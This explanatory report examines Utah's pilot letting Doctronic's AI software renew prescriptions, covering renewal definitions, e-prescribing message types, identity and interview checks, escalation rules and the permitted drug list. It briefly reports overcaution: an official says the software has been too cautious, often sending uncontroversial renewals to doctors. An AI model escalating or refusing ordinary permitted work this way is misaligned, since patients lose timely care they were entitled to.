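A drug's form can matter as much as its dose. Bupropion, an antidepressant, comes as a sustained-release (SR) tablet that patients usually take twice a day and an extended-release (XL) tablet that they take once a day. Legion's drug list, as TechRepublic describes it, specifies bupropion SR and XL. Schedule C of the Doctronic agreement lists bupropion without specifying the form. It does the same for budesonide, a steroid that comes as an inhaler, a nasal spray and a capsule for bowel disease. The list alone would not prevent a switch from spray to capsule, but Doctronic's software should detect one because it must confirm the route along with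 the name, dose and frequency.

A new dosing frequency counts as a change even when the total daily dose stays the same. When a patient moves from 50 mg twice a day to 100 mg once a day, the drug's level in the blood rises higher after each dose and has longer to fall before the next.

Quantity and days' supply usually affect convenience rather than treatment. The Utah Board of Pharmacy's *May 2025 Utah State Newsletter* (2025) explains that a pharmacist may combine refills into one larger dispensing of up to 100 days' supply. The lisinopril patient with five refills could collect 90 tablets at once without a new order. The pharmacist must judge that this is appropriate, the drug can't be a controlled substance, and the prescriber must not have ruled it out. Quantity becomes part of the treatment when, as in the newsletter's example, a clinician worried about an overdose orders the pharmacist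 to dispense no more than 60 tablets of amitriptyline, an older antidepressant. The same concern could arise in the pilot, because Doctronic may renew nortriptyline, a closely related drug that is also dangerous in overdose.

The label on a prescription bottle often omits the indication (the condition that the drug treats), yet the same drug can be a different treatment when the indication changes. Men with erectile dysfunction take sildenafil before sex, while patients with pulmonary hypertension (high pressure in the arteries of the lungs) usually take it three times a day. Schedule C lists both conditions. It gives one or two diagnoses for each drug but doesn't say whether Doctronic may renew the drug for anything else. The software must "determine and verify" the condition, and because pharmacy data omit the clinical reasons, it will usually have to rely on the patient.

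Duration is the hardest field to check, because the prescriber may not have written down when the drug should stop. A doctor might prescribe omeprazole to reduce stomach acid and plan to stop it after two months. The pharmacy record would show two 30-day fills, just as it would at the start of lifelong treatment. The contract forbids the software from extending the course because that would modify the treatment plan, but the FAQ doesn't address this.

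### How the e-prescribing standard sorts orders

US clinics and pharmacies exchange electronic prescriptions in SCRIPT, a format maintained by an industry standards body, the National Council for Prescription Drug Programs (NCPDP). A clinic sends a NewRx message to order a drug and a CancelRx to withdraw an order. A pharmacy sends an RxRenewalRequest to ask for more refills or an RxChangeRequest to propose a change to the prescription, and the prescriber replies to each with a matching response.

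When the lisinopril patient has used the last refill, the pharmacy asks the prescriber for more, according to *RxRenewal*, a guide from Surescripts, which runs a national network for these messages. The pharmacy may not ask if the prescriber has prohibited renewal requests for that prescription. The prescriber can answer "approved", "approved with changes", "denied", "replace" or "pending".

According to Surescripts, a prescriber who changes anything other than the number of refills should answer a renewal request with "replace". "Approved with changes" therefore seems to allow only a different number of refills. Raising a patient's dose to 20 mg, for example, calls for a replacement.

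The same phrase, "approved with changes", covers much more in reply to a change request. In an example from Health Samurai, a health-software company, a pharmacy can't get Lipitor 20 mg and asks to substitute generic atorvastatin 20 mg. The prescriber accepts the generic but doubles the dose, from one tablet daily to two, and sends the reply as "approved with changes".

Utah can't define a renewal by the message labels in SCRIPT, the electronic prescribing standard. A prescriber can answer a renewal request with a replacement, which may change any field except the patient's date of birth. Older versions of SCRIPT had no replacement. According to ONC, the federal office for health information technology, prescribers instead sent a denial with a new prescription to follow. A doctor who changed the dose therefore used to send a denial and now sends a replacement, although the clinical decision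 is the same.

A prescriber may also write a new prescription for an unchanged treatment. If the prescriber wants to send the drug to a different pharmacy, Health Samurai advises denying the old pharmacy's request and sending a new prescription to the new one. NextGen's *RxChange Response Types*, a guide to a clinic record system, explains that approving a pharmacy's change request makes the original medication entry inactive and creates a new one. A patient who switched from Lipitor to its generic this way would seem to have stopped one drug and started another.

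The agreement doesn't specify which message type Doctronic uses for renewals. It probably sends them as new prescriptions (NewRx) rather than renewal responses, because the patient starts the request on a website and the pharmacy would send its own request to the original prescriber. The message type affects how much of the drug the patient can get. Surescripts counts the first dispensing plus the refills in a NewRx, but only the refills in a renewal response. An entry of 90 tablets with one refill therefore comes to 180 tablets in a NewRx and 90 in a renewal response. If Doctronic uses NewRx, it should set the refills to zero, or one approval could supply twice the 90-day maximum.

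An addition to SCRIPT for nursing homes comes closer to the distinction that Utah needs. In version 10.1, approved in 2007, NCPDP (2014) defined a "significant change" as any change to the drug, form, strength, dosage or route, and gave changes in frequency a separate code. The definition leaves out quantity, which fits the idea that a larger supply of the same drug is the same treatment. But it also leaves out the indication and the planned duration, where an otherwise matching order is most likely to mislead. Replacing one 20 mg tablet with two 10 mg tablets would count as significant because the strength changes, even though the total dose stays the same.

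### The same order for a changed patient

A new order can match the old one in every field and still be wrong because the patient has changed. Suppose a patient takes 10 mg of lisinopril and their blood pressure has risen to 170/100. Another 90 days at 10 mg counts as a renewal, so the rule allows it, but a doctor would probably want to adjust the treatment. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the objection that Doctronic's system can't measure a patient's blood pressure, whereas a pharmacist can.

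Utah's documents are inconsistent about whether the patient must be stable or only the prescription. One FAQ answer limits the renewal pilots to "stable, existing prescriptions", and another says that patients in unstable condition have not been included. Doctronic's agreement does not require patients to be stable to enter. It relies on the software to ask about recent changes in health and to escalate when something seems wrong.

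Legion's agreement is stricter. According to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*, patients must be stable, have an existing treatment plan with a licensed psychiatrist and have had no psychiatric hospitalization in the past year. The hospitalization rule is especially useful because it replaces part of a vague judgment about stability with a checkable fact. Legion's software must also escalate worsening symptoms, as TechRepublic reports, even if the patient asks for the same drug and dose.

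Insurers have also had to define continuing treatment. Under its policy on exceptions to its drug list, University of Utah Health Plans checks that the member has been on the same therapy, dose and product. The member's condition must have remained stable or improved, and they must have taken the drug as directed for at least the last 60 days. The insurer is deciding what to pay for, not whether a drug is safe, but its wording covers both the prescription and the patient, which Doctronic's general rule does not.

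Comparing a new prescription with the old one is easier than assessing the patient. Software can do it field by field, and an auditor can repeat the check months later. Utah's ban on treatment changes should therefore prevent a doubled dose much more reliably than it prevents the renewal of a dose that no longer suits the patient.

### Restarting after a lapse

Some patients will ask Doctronic for a drug they stopped taking months ago. The agreement allows renewals of drugs that a licensed provider has "previously prescribed", which, taken literally, includes a drug prescribed years ago. Other passages suggest a narrower meaning. The patient has to photograph their "current medication", although an old label is accepted, and Schedule A refers to a "verified" prescription. But the agreement sets no maximum gap in treatment.

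Utah's emergency-refill rule is clearer. It covers only drugs the patient is currently taking, so a pharmacist could not use it to restart one the patient has stopped.

A gap in treatment can make a patient's previous dose unsafe. For example, Doctronic may renew terazosin for high blood pressure or an enlarged prostate. The drug can make people faint when they first take it, so doctors start with 1 mg at bedtime and raise the dose gradually. Under its US labeling, a patient who has stopped for several days should go back to the starting dose. Someone who took 10 mg until March therefore can't safely resume 10 mg in June. Ordering 1 mg instead would be a dose change, which the software isn't permitted to make, so it has to escalate the request. Ropinirole, for Parkinson's disease and restless legs, may also need a gradual restart.

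The reason for the gap matters as much as its length. If the patient ran out and couldn't get an appointment, the clinician's plan still stands. If the patient quit because the drug made them dizzy, someone needs to reconsider the plan. If a clinician stopped the drug, the patient is really asking for a new treatment.

Pharmacy data can show a gap but not the reason for it. If a pharmacy dispensed 30 once-daily tablets on 1 March, the tablets should have run out on 30 March, and a request on 28 June comes 90 days late. But the patient may have had tablets left over from earlier fills or spent part of that time in a hospital that supplied the drug, so the software would have to ask the patient about the gap.

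It would be better to set a maximum gap in treatment for each drug, perhaps a few days for terazosin and several weeks for a statin, than to send every lapsed patient to a physician. Patients would still go to a physician, however short the gap, if anyone had stopped the drug on purpose. Sending every lapsed patient would be the most cautious policy, but it would turn away many of the people Utah wants to help, since someone without a doctor may well run out of medication before finding Doctronic.

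### Hard cases

The table applies the test to eight requests, assuming that the drug is on Doctronic's list and that the patient has no new symptoms unless the request implies them.

| Request | What the agreement settles | What it leaves open | Safer reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days of a drug that the patient used to get 30 days at a time | Doctronic may issue either length | Whether it must match the last clinician's quantity | Renewal, unless the prescriber kept the supply short for safety or monitoring |
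| A generic in place of a brand | The drug list uses generic names | What to do if the prescriber insisted on the brand | Renewal, if the strength, form and release type match and the prescriber did not insist |
| Two 10 mg tablets in place of one 20 mg tablet | The software must confirm the exact dose | Whether it may choose a different strength that gives the same dose | Same treatment, but a pharmacist or physician should make the swap and explain it |
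| A drug that the patient stopped three months ago | A licensed provider must have prescribed it before | How long a gap may be, and whether the reason matters | Restart, so escalate |
| An as-needed drug that the patient now takes daily | The software must ask about symptoms and whether the drug works | Whether heavier use under the same label is a change in frequency | Escalate, even if the label would stay the same |
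| A second steroid taper | The software may issue only 30, 60 or 90 days | Whether a finished course counts as a drug "previously prescribed" | Initiation, so a physician decides |
| A drug continued past its intended end | The software may not modify the treatment plan | How it would learn the intended end date | Treatment change, unless a clinician has confirmed that the patient should continue |
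| The same drug for a new complaint | The software must verify the condition | Whether the diagnoses in Schedule C are limits or only descriptions | Initiation, so a physician decides |

Going from 30 days to 90 is the easiest of these cases, but it differs slightly from a pharmacist combining three refills, because the pharmacist dispenses tablets that the prescriber has already authorized, while Doctronic authorizes 90 more days. The patient takes the same daily tablet but could go two months longer before anyone asks how they are doing.

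The tablet swap leaves the prescribed dose unchanged, but it could lead a patient to take the wrong dose at home. A patient who still has some 20 mg tablets may read the new label, take two of the old ones and get 40 mg. A pharmacist who swaps the tablets at the counter can warn the patient about this.

The software could easily miss a change in how often a patient uses an as-needed drug, because the label may stay the same and the patient may not have asked to change it. An albuterol inhaler, which opens the airways during an asthma attack, commonly holds 200 puffs. That lasts 50 weeks for a patient who takes two puffs twice a week, but only 25 days for one who takes two puffs four times a day and probably has badly controlled asthma. Days' supply is also unreliable for these drugs, since the pharmacy has to guess how often the patient will need them. The software should ask how many puffs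 the patient takes now and compare the answer with earlier use.

Copying an old order for a steroid taper is a mistake, because the new order would be an initiation even if it matched the first one exactly. A standard pack of methylprednisolone contains 21 tablets of 4 mg. The patient takes six on the first day, five on the second and so on down to one on the sixth. A month later the patient is taking none, so a second pack would raise the dose from zero to 24 mg in a day. The pack also lasts only six days, which is shorter than Doctronic's minimum supply of 30 days.

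It isn't clear whether the AI office's proposed ban on such renewals has taken effect. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide presentation for the Medical Licensing Board, lists "clarification of process on certain drugs" as one of the enhancements to the pilot but doesn't name the drugs.

Treatment that continues past its intended end is harder to recognize than a second taper because the patient may never have stopped taking the drug. Ketorolac, a painkiller on Doctronic's list, is an extreme example. US labeling limits treatment with the tablets to five days in total, so even a 30-day renewal would far exceed the limit. Ketorolac also comes as eye drops, and Schedule C doesn't specify which form it covers. How long omeprazole should be taken depends on the patient, since some people need it for years. Asking "Did your doctor tell you when to stop?" would catch some of these cases,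 but patients forget and doctors don't always tell them.

Prescribing a drug for a new complaint should count as a new treatment, even if the patient already has tablets of it at home. Suppose a doctor prescribed cyclobenzaprine, a muscle relaxant, for back spasms last year, and the patient now wants it for neck pain. The pain could come from a pinched nerve or an injury, and no clinician has evaluated it. According to the FAQ, software that evaluates a patient's "initial clinical presentation" and recommends treatment needs a care pathway agreement like Nolla Health's, which Doctronic doesn't have.

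## What the system checks before it renews, and what it may answer

Doctronic's software can't examine anyone, and the only outside record it consults is the Surescripts pharmacy database. It learns almost everything else from the patient. Under Schedule B of the agreement published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the software first confirms who the patient is, then reads a photograph of the label, queries Surescripts, interviews the patient and decides.

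### Proving who the patient is

Before the chatbot discusses a renewal, it has to give Doctronic's name and contact details, disclose that it is generative AI, explain how the company will use the patient's data and tell the patient how to complain to the state. The patient must acknowledge all this. Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026) reports that patients use the website to confirm that they are in Utah, enter the drug they want, choose a Utah pharmacy, upload an identity document and a selfie, and pay $4.

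Schedule B requires the identity check to meet IAL2, a federal standard for proving identity remotely. A successful check ties a verified name to one account, so that nobody can collect extra supplies of a drug by opening several accounts. People without a valid identity document may be unable to pass.

The identity check proves who was in front of the camera, but someone else may answer the medical questions. For example, a daughter who manages her father's pills might hold up the phone for his selfie and then type the answers herself. The contract covers Utah residents, but users confirm on the website that they are in Utah. A visitor from Nevada could truthfully do so, and the agreement doesn't require the software to check the address on the identity document.

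### The photograph and the pharmacy query

Next, the patient photographs the pill bottle or an old prescription label. The software reads the drug, the dose and the prescribing details, and compares the name on the label with the patient's verified identity. The match could fail if the label is worn or the patient's surname has changed by marriage. A patient who sorts pills into a weekly box may have thrown the bottle away.

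Under Schedule B, if the software can't identify the patient or read the prescription, it declines the request and gives an email address for technical support, and no clinician sees the request. The FAQ from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gives a different impression by listing a mismatch in the patient's identity or record among the events that make a tool stop and hand the case to a person. A support agent is a person and may be able to help with a blurry photograph, but can't prescribe.

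A legible label can still be out of date, so the software then queries Surescripts for the patient's latest prescription. If the label is for 10 mg of lisinopril but the latest prescription, from two months ago, is for 20 mg, the software must send the case to a provider licensed in Utah. This is the most exact escalation rule in Schedule B, and an auditor could check it from the two records alone.

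Schedule B has no rule for a query that finds no record, which could happen if a free clinic handed the patient the drug directly. A label without a matching record might count as "conflicting information", which triggers escalation, but a missing record doesn't strictly conflict with anything. Schedule B also doesn't require the software to check for unused refills, even though a patient who has two left needs a call to the pharmacy rather than a renewal.

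### The eight-part interview

Once the prescription passes these checks, the chatbot takes a medication history in eight parts. The table shows the purpose of each part and how it could go wrong with someone who takes lisinopril.

| Part | What the software tries to establish | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Medication | Exact drug, dose, frequency and route | The patient reads out the label but actually takes half a tablet |
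| Indication | The condition the drug treats | The patient answers "blood pressure", but the doctor prescribed it for heart failure |
| Effectiveness | Whether the drug still works | The patient has no recent blood-pressure reading |
| Safety | New side effects | The patient blames a cold for the dry cough that lisinopril often causes |
| Interactions | Every other drug and supplement | The patient doesn't think of ibuprofen or a potassium salt substitute as medicine |
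| Clinical status | Recent illness, and whether the patient has had the right laboratory tests | The patient had the test but never learned the result |
| Allergies | Known allergies and new sensitivities | The patient never connected a swollen lip with the drug |
| Symptoms | Symptoms of the condition or the drug | High blood pressure usually causes none |

Schedule B requires the software to ask about the "completion" of appropriate laboratory tests, but not to obtain the results. This is a large gap, because a patient who had a kidney test in March can truthfully answer yes even if the result was bad and they never learned of it because the clinic sent its letter to an old address.

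The American College of Physicians, which represents internists, wrote to the chair of Utah's medical board that a refill request may be a chance to catch a worsening condition, a complication of the drug or the need for a follow-up visit. An interview can catch these only if the patient has noticed something. Alan Smith, the board's chair, told AP that when he sees patients after six months, their medical history or situation has often changed.

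The interview might still be better than the hurried approvals some patients now get from covering clinicians, because the chatbot has to go through all eight parts every time. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy mentions feedback that the tool sometimes collects a more thorough history, but describes it as anecdotal, on its page about the pilot's progress, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

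### Renewal, escalation or a dead end

The software compares the patient's answers with "evidence-based clinical guidelines", which the agreement doesn't name. If it finds a renewal appropriate, it sends the order to the pharmacy. If not, it escalates the case to a physician. During the opening phase, a physician approves orders before they go to the pharmacy.

Under Schedule B, the software must escalate if a case is more complex than "predetermined safety thresholds" allow, if it finds conflicting information, or if the patient's condition suggests a complication of the drug. The patient can ask for a human at any point, and a pharmacist who doubts an order can send it to a Doctronic physician. The company must run automated monitoring for dangerous interactions and signs that a patient is deteriorating, and have a language model review every conversation. The agreement doesn't give the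 thresholds, so an outsider who read the transcript of a bad renewal couldn't tell whether the software had broken its own rules or followed rules that were too loose.

The agreement is also unclear about refusals. It requires Doctronic to report monthly how many requests its software denied, but the workflow in Schedule B has no step at which the software denies a request on medical grounds. The state's five-month results, as reported in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, don't resolve this because they include no denials. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for reasons that included new laboratory work and complications.

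Doctronic may be counting denials as escalations. It may also be leaving people who never got past the photograph out of its safety figures. That would be a problem, because those people leave without a drug and no clinician has seen their request.

Doctronic probably has a financial reason to escalate fewer cases, although the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its FAQ that a company "gains nothing by escalating less". Doctronic has to find a physician for every escalated case, and the office also promises there that patients in any active pilot can consult one for free at any hour. A $4 fee won't pay for much of a doctor's time. Schedule B also makes the software's approval rate one of the benchmarks for the first phase, without setting a target. This pressure doesn't seem to have had much effect so far, since Boyd told AP that the software has been too cautious and often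 sends uncontroversial decisions to doctors.

Schedule B provides for immediate attention from a physician in urgent cases but sets no deadline for other cases. Once a physician takes over and talks to the patient, that physician is practicing medicine under the ordinary rules, and the state's promise not to discipline clinicians who only lend their names no longer applies.

### What a dispensing record can't show

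A dispensing record shows what happened at pharmacies, for example that one supplied 90 lisinopril tablets on 1 May. It may not show that a drug was stopped, because that usually happens in a doctor's office or a hospital.

Suppose that on 10 May a doctor tells this patient to stop lisinopril because a blood test found too much potassium. The 90 tablets would have lasted until 29 July. Until then, the record looks the same as if the patient were still taking one tablet a day. If the patient misunderstood the doctor and asks Doctronic for more on 28 July, the request comes when a renewal would normally be due.

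The doctor could send the pharmacy a CancelRx message to withdraw any remaining refills. But a doctor who gives the instruction in person may not send one, and canceling the prescription wouldn't erase the fill of 1 May. If the doctor had replaced lisinopril with losartan, the record would show a losartan fill, which should trigger questions from the software, but stopping a drug without replacing it adds no new fill to the record.

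A patient who understood the instruction wouldn't normally ask for more, so the danger is greatest for people who are confused about their treatment. Doctronic's list includes donepezil and memantine, two drugs for dementia. For patients with dementia, the interview is a weak safeguard against the error that the pharmacy record can't catch.

One wrong renewal also makes the next more likely. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic sends its refill data to Surescripts, so that other clinicians' systems can access it, but doesn't alert the patient's primary-care doctor. If the software renews a drug that a doctor has stopped, the patient's refill history will show a new fill, and the patient will appear to be taking the drug when another clinician or program checks that history.

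Health records and patients can fill some of these gaps, though neither is fully reliable.

| Question | Dispensing record | Health record | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a pharmacy supply the drug? | Usually | Often shows only that a clinician ordered it | Usually knows |
| Is the patient taking it? | No | Only if a clinician asked and wrote it down | Best source, if candid |
| Has a clinician stopped it? | Not reliably | Usually, if that clinician's notes are available | Yes, if the patient understood |
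| What did the last kidney test show? | No | Yes, if the result is available | Rarely knows the number |
| Why did the doctor prescribe it? | Usually not | Usually | Often, but perhaps vaguely |

### The May memorandum on health records

Critics of the pilot objected that Doctronic didn't have access to patients' full records. In its memorandum of 6 May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require that access. The office called the health record a "clinical narrative" and the Surescripts history a "fill record", and it acknowledged that a decision based on the health record is more defensible when the answer depends on recent tests or examinations.

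The memorandum gives specific examples of what the narrative adds. Creatinine, a measure of kidney function, matters for metformin and for blood-pressure drugs that leave the body through the kidneys, and liver enzymes matter for statins. A series of blood-pressure and pulse readings can show that a treatment has begun to push either too low. The record may also describe a bad reaction to a single dose, which would show up in pharmacy data only as a missing refill. It may include a doctor's suspicion that the patient is skipping pills or giving them away, or a plan for when to repeat a test.

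The office then argued that clinicians often renew drugs without this information. By 2021, about 96% of US acute-care hospitals outside the federal system and 78% of office-based physicians used certified electronic records, but those records often don't reach other providers. Emergency doctors may rely on Surescripts or the patient's memory. Telehealth companies have for years refilled long-term drugs without the regular doctor's file, and pharmacists issue emergency refills from dispensing data. In the office's view, requiring Doctronic to have full records would hold it to a standard that several ordinary services don't meet.

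The office weakened this comparison by conceding that missing history matters most in chronic care, which is all the pilot covers. In the busy clinic, its closest comparison, a covering clinician who approves renewals in a hurry can usually open the patient's chart when something looks odd, while Doctronic's software may have no chart. The memorandum also compares only how much information each service has and gives no rate of harm for any of them, so it can't show that renewing drugs with so little information is acceptable anywhere.

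The office set out three options:

- **Option A** would let the software renew a drug only if Doctronic could retrieve the patient's records from another provider, or if the patient agreed to a free telehealth appointment on the first or second visit to the platform. The appointment would create a health record at Doctronic. Retrieval could go through TEFCA, a federal framework that links networks for exchanging records.
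- **Option B** would make Doctronic recommend record retrieval or a free appointment on the first or second visit. A patient could decline both and still get a renewal, but Doctronic would have to record the reason.
- **Option C** would leave the pilot unchanged.

The office recommended B because it worried that A would shut out people whose old provider isn't on an accessible network, who have no provider or who don't want an appointment. National estimates of adults without a primary-care provider run from 9.7% to about 25%, and the office's figure for Utah is near the top of that range.

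These figures overstate how many people A would exclude. Someone without a regular doctor could still qualify by accepting the free appointment, so A would exclude only those who turned it down or couldn't manage a telehealth visit. The burden might fall more heavily on Doctronic, which would have to staff the appointments. A also protects patients less than it seems to, because a first video visit doesn't provide last year's kidney results, though the clinician can order a new test.

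The office also reasoned that physicians were already reviewing every renewal. But those physicians judge each renewal from the information the AI has gathered, according to TechTarget, so they can't make up for a missing record. Their review is also due to taper off, and records will still be needed after that.

B's strongest advantage is that it would produce data without turning patients away. But Utah couldn't tell from a list of reasons for declining how often a missing record leads to a bad renewal. It could measure that more directly while physicians still review each case. When a patient consents to retrieval, the physician could first decide from the interview and the pharmacy history, then open the full record and decide again. The share of decisions that changed would be a rough estimate of how much the full record adds, at least for patients who consent.

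### Whether Option B took effect

The memorandum recommends B but doesn't put it into force. Boyd could do that by amending Schedule B.

The best sign that he did is that the State of Utah's slides for the medical board list "Improved EHR [electronic health record] and continuity of care requirements" among the enhancements to the pilot. The slides don't give the requirements' terms or starting date, and the phrase could describe a version of B or something else.

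The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's FAQ includes an answer on what has changed in the contract. The answer mentions new criteria for moving to the second phase and the removal of flecainide and the headache drug butalbital from the list, but it doesn't mention health records. That omission isn't conclusive, because the answer also leaves out other enhancements from the slides, such as outside validation of Doctronic's data. The slides mention the removal of only one drug, so they are probably older than the FAQ and may describe changes that the office was still preparing.

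Utah therefore seems to have moved toward B, but its published documents don't show that Doctronic has to follow it. Until the state publishes a signed amendment that settles this, a patient can't assume that the software will look for, or even ask for, their health record.

### When the right answer is another dose

Even if the patient's record were perfect, the software would have to refer the case to a physician whenever the patient needed a different dose, another drug or no drug at all.

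The patient's safety then depends on the handover. A physician has to become available, and the patient has to stay for the conversation. The patient might be at work, or might close the page because they expected the quick renewal the website offered.

The restriction could also distort how the software handles borderline cases. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is slightly low but they feel well. A doctor might halve the dose and check again in two weeks. The software must either renew a dose that may be a little too high or take up a physician's time with a small adjustment. If Doctronic tunes it to escalate less, more patients will stay on doses that a doctor would have changed.

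### When a refusal stops the treatment

If the software refuses a renewal and nobody else supplies the drug before the patient runs out, the patient's dose drops to zero. A refusal can therefore be less cautious than it seems, even though the software orders nothing. The agreement forbids the software to modify a treatment plan, but a refusal can stop the treatment entirely.

Stopping some of the drugs on Doctronic's list abruptly is dangerous or very unpleasant. The list includes several beta-blockers, such as atenolol, metoprolol and propranolol, which slow the heart and lower blood pressure. US labels warn that people with heart disease who stop them suddenly may have worse chest pain or a heart attack. Baclofen, a muscle relaxant, can cause hallucinations and seizures if stopped abruptly. People who suddenly stop paroxetine or venlafaxine, both antidepressants, may become dizzy and nauseated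 and feel sensations like electric shocks. Venlafaxine leaves the body quickly, so these symptoms can begin within a day or two.

Suppose a patient who takes 50 mg of metoprolol twice a day for angina (chest pain from narrowed heart arteries) reports feeling faint, and their watch shows a pulse of 42. Another 30 days at the same dose might make them collapse, but stopping suddenly might cause a heart attack. A doctor may want to examine them the same day and, if the drug is the cause, reduce the dose under supervision. The label advises doing this gradually, over one to two weeks where possible. This requires an order for a lower dose, which the software can't write.

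A refusal can do the same damage when nothing is medically wrong. A patient taking metoprolol might have six tablets left, enough for three days, and have thrown away the labeled bottle. The software can't verify the prescription, so it gives the patient the address for technical support. Unless support replies quickly or the patient finds another source, they will stop the drug on the fourth day even though no clinician decided they should.

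Doctronic could reduce this risk by asking how many tablets the patient has left, a question Schedule B doesn't include in the interview. The answer would let the company give patients who are about to run out priority in the physicians' queue, and warn those it turns away to contact their doctor or ask a pharmacist about an emergency refill. The software can't cover a short gap on its own, because the smallest supply it may authorize is 30 days.

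### A lisinopril patient with dizziness and no recent kidney test

Suppose a 68-year-old woman asks for another 90 days of lisinopril, 10 mg once a day. Her doctor has retired. She proves her identity, and her bottle matches the latest prescription in Surescripts. A pharmacy supplied 90 tablets 85 days ago, so she should have five left, and every check so far supports renewal.

During the interview, she mentions that she has felt dizzy for two weeks, mostly when she stands up. She doesn't own a blood-pressure monitor, and her last kidney test was 18 months ago.

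The dizziness should trigger escalation, because Schedule B covers signs of a possible complication from the drug. Her blood pressure may be too low. She may also be dehydrated after a stomach illness, in which case lisinopril could contribute to kidney injury. But the cause could be an inner-ear problem unrelated to the drug. The chatbot can ask about vomiting, fainting, black stools and whether the room spins. Her answers would help a physician decide how urgent the case is, but no one could determine her blood pressure or potassium level from them.

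A Doctronic physician could have her measure her blood pressure at a pharmacy and order a blood test. If the reading were 104/62 sitting and 82/54 standing, the physician might pause the drug or cut the dose to 5 mg, depending on the cause. If it were 148/88 and the room spun whenever she rolled over in bed, cutting the dose would probably be a mistake. If her potassium were 5.9, well above the usual upper limit of about 5, the physician would have to reconsider the drug whatever her blood pressure. The software received the same request in all three situations and couldn't have told them apart.

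Sending her away without a physician would also be a clinical decision, because she could miss doses. Lisinopril doesn't usually cause a sudden rebound when people stop it, so a few missed days would probably do little harm if she takes it for high blood pressure. Doctronic's list also allows it for heart failure, where a lapse is more worrying. The physician needs to know which condition she has and should ideally reach her within five days. If the test results will take longer, the physician can decide whether a short supply at the old dose, a lower dose or a brief pause is safest in the meantime.

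Her health record might answer part of the question. If she agreed to retrieval under Option B, Doctronic might find normal kidney test results from an urgent-care clinic four months ago. Those would be reassuring about the period before the dizziness began, but they wouldn't show much about the past two weeks, so she would still need a physician.

Now suppose she felt well and lacked only the kidney test. The agreement has the software ask about testing but doesn't specify what it must do if the test is overdue. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed firm laboratory rules for chlorthalidone and several blood thinners, but none for lisinopril. In the early results, the software sometimes escalated for laboratory work. Physicians wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for 9% of the renewals it recommended, TechTarget reports. During the first phase,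 a physician can hold such a renewal until the result arrives, but in the second, she could have her 90 tablets before a physician noticed that the test was missing.

If the dizziness leads a Doctronic physician to lower her dose, her next regular doctor may never learn why. Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive that the company leaves it to patients to tell their primary-care providers. The new doctor could find the 5 mg tablets in her Surescripts history, but not the dizziness, and might put her back on 10 mg if her blood pressure was raised.

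## Which drugs the system may renew

A physician usually has a few days to respond to dizziness in a patient who takes lisinopril, but in a patient who takes apixaban, dizziness may be the first sign of internal bleeding. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gives similar examples in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*. If a patient asking for a renewal mentions a headache or a rash, a clinician has to work out whether the drug caused it. A headache could mean bleeding in the brain if the patient takes apixaban, but it rarely matters if the patient takes cetirizine for hay fever.

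The renewal-only rule limits what the software may do with a prescription but applies to every drug equally. On its own, it would let Doctronic renew warfarin, an older blood thinner whose dose depends on regular blood tests, and methotrexate, which arthritis patients take once a week and which can kill them if they take it daily. Schedule A of the agreement published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy therefore forbids the software to renew any drug that isn't in Schedule C. Listing the allowed drugs is safer than listing the banned ones, because a drug that nobody has considered can't be renewed until someone adds it.

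The list limits which drugs the software may renew but not their strength. For example, it includes the antidepressant citalopram, which US labeling limits to 20 mg a day for patients over 60 because higher doses can disturb the heart's rhythm. A 61-year-old who has taken 40 mg a day for years could request a renewal, and Schedule C would not rule that out. The software would have to check the patient's age and escalate the request.

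### The 192 entries

Each entry in Schedule C gives a drug's generic name, one or two diagnoses and a class.

| Class | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inflammation and pain | 50 | Ibuprofen, albuterol, cetirizine, prednisone |
| Cardiovascular | 42 | Lisinopril, atorvastatin, metoprolol, furosemide |
| Digestion and nutrition | 32 | Omeprazole, ondansetron, folic acid |
| Mental and brain health | 21 | Sertraline, donepezil, rizatriptan |
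| Women's health | 15 | Birth control pills, estradiol, oxybutynin |
| Metabolic | 12 | Metformin, levothyroxine, allopurinol |
| Eye | 8 | Latanoprost, timolol |
| Men's health | 7 | Tamsulosin, finasteride, sildenafil |
| Preventing clots | 5 | Apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel, ticagrelor, aspirin |

Many of these drugs are not maintenance medications, although the office's May memorandum calls them that. Doctronic's application describes the pilot as covering "the most commonly prescribed medications in Utah", which probably explains why cough medicine is on the list. Patients can buy more than two dozen of the drugs, including melatonin and vitamin E, without a prescription. Doctronic has therefore received less prescribing power than the 192 entries suggest.

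The classes are also rough. Asthma inhalers, allergy pills and steroids all count as inflammation and pain, while three bladder drugs that men also take count as women's health. This grouping could affect safety because each "medication group" now becomes eligible for lighter physician review after 250 filled prescriptions, according to the FAQ from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The FAQ doesn't define the groups. If they match the classes in Schedule C, 250 renewals of allergy pills and inhalers could qualify prednisone for lighter review before a physician had checked a single prednisone renewal. The five drugs that prevent clots have their own class, so they would need 250 filled prescriptions among them.

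### What the list leaves out

In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists four exclusions: controlled substances, injectable drugs, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. It cites the agreement for all four, but the agreement mentions only controlled substances. The other three exclusions are binding only if Schedule C leaves those drugs out.

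The list contains no antibiotics, so the antibiotic exclusion holds. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes a worry that people with substance use disorders might manipulate the software to get drugs. The exclusion of controlled substances helps with this, because nobody can get oxycodone by lying to Doctronic's software. The same article says pain management drugs are excluded, which must mean opioids, because Schedule C contains ibuprofen, naproxen and several other painkillers. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* also excludes drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), most of which are controlled stimulants.

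However, excluding controlled substances does not exclude every dangerous drug. Warfarin and methotrexate can be dangerous, but they are not controlled because people are unlikely to abuse them. The office therefore goes too far in claiming in its FAQ that the exclusion "keeps these pilots to medications with established safety profiles".

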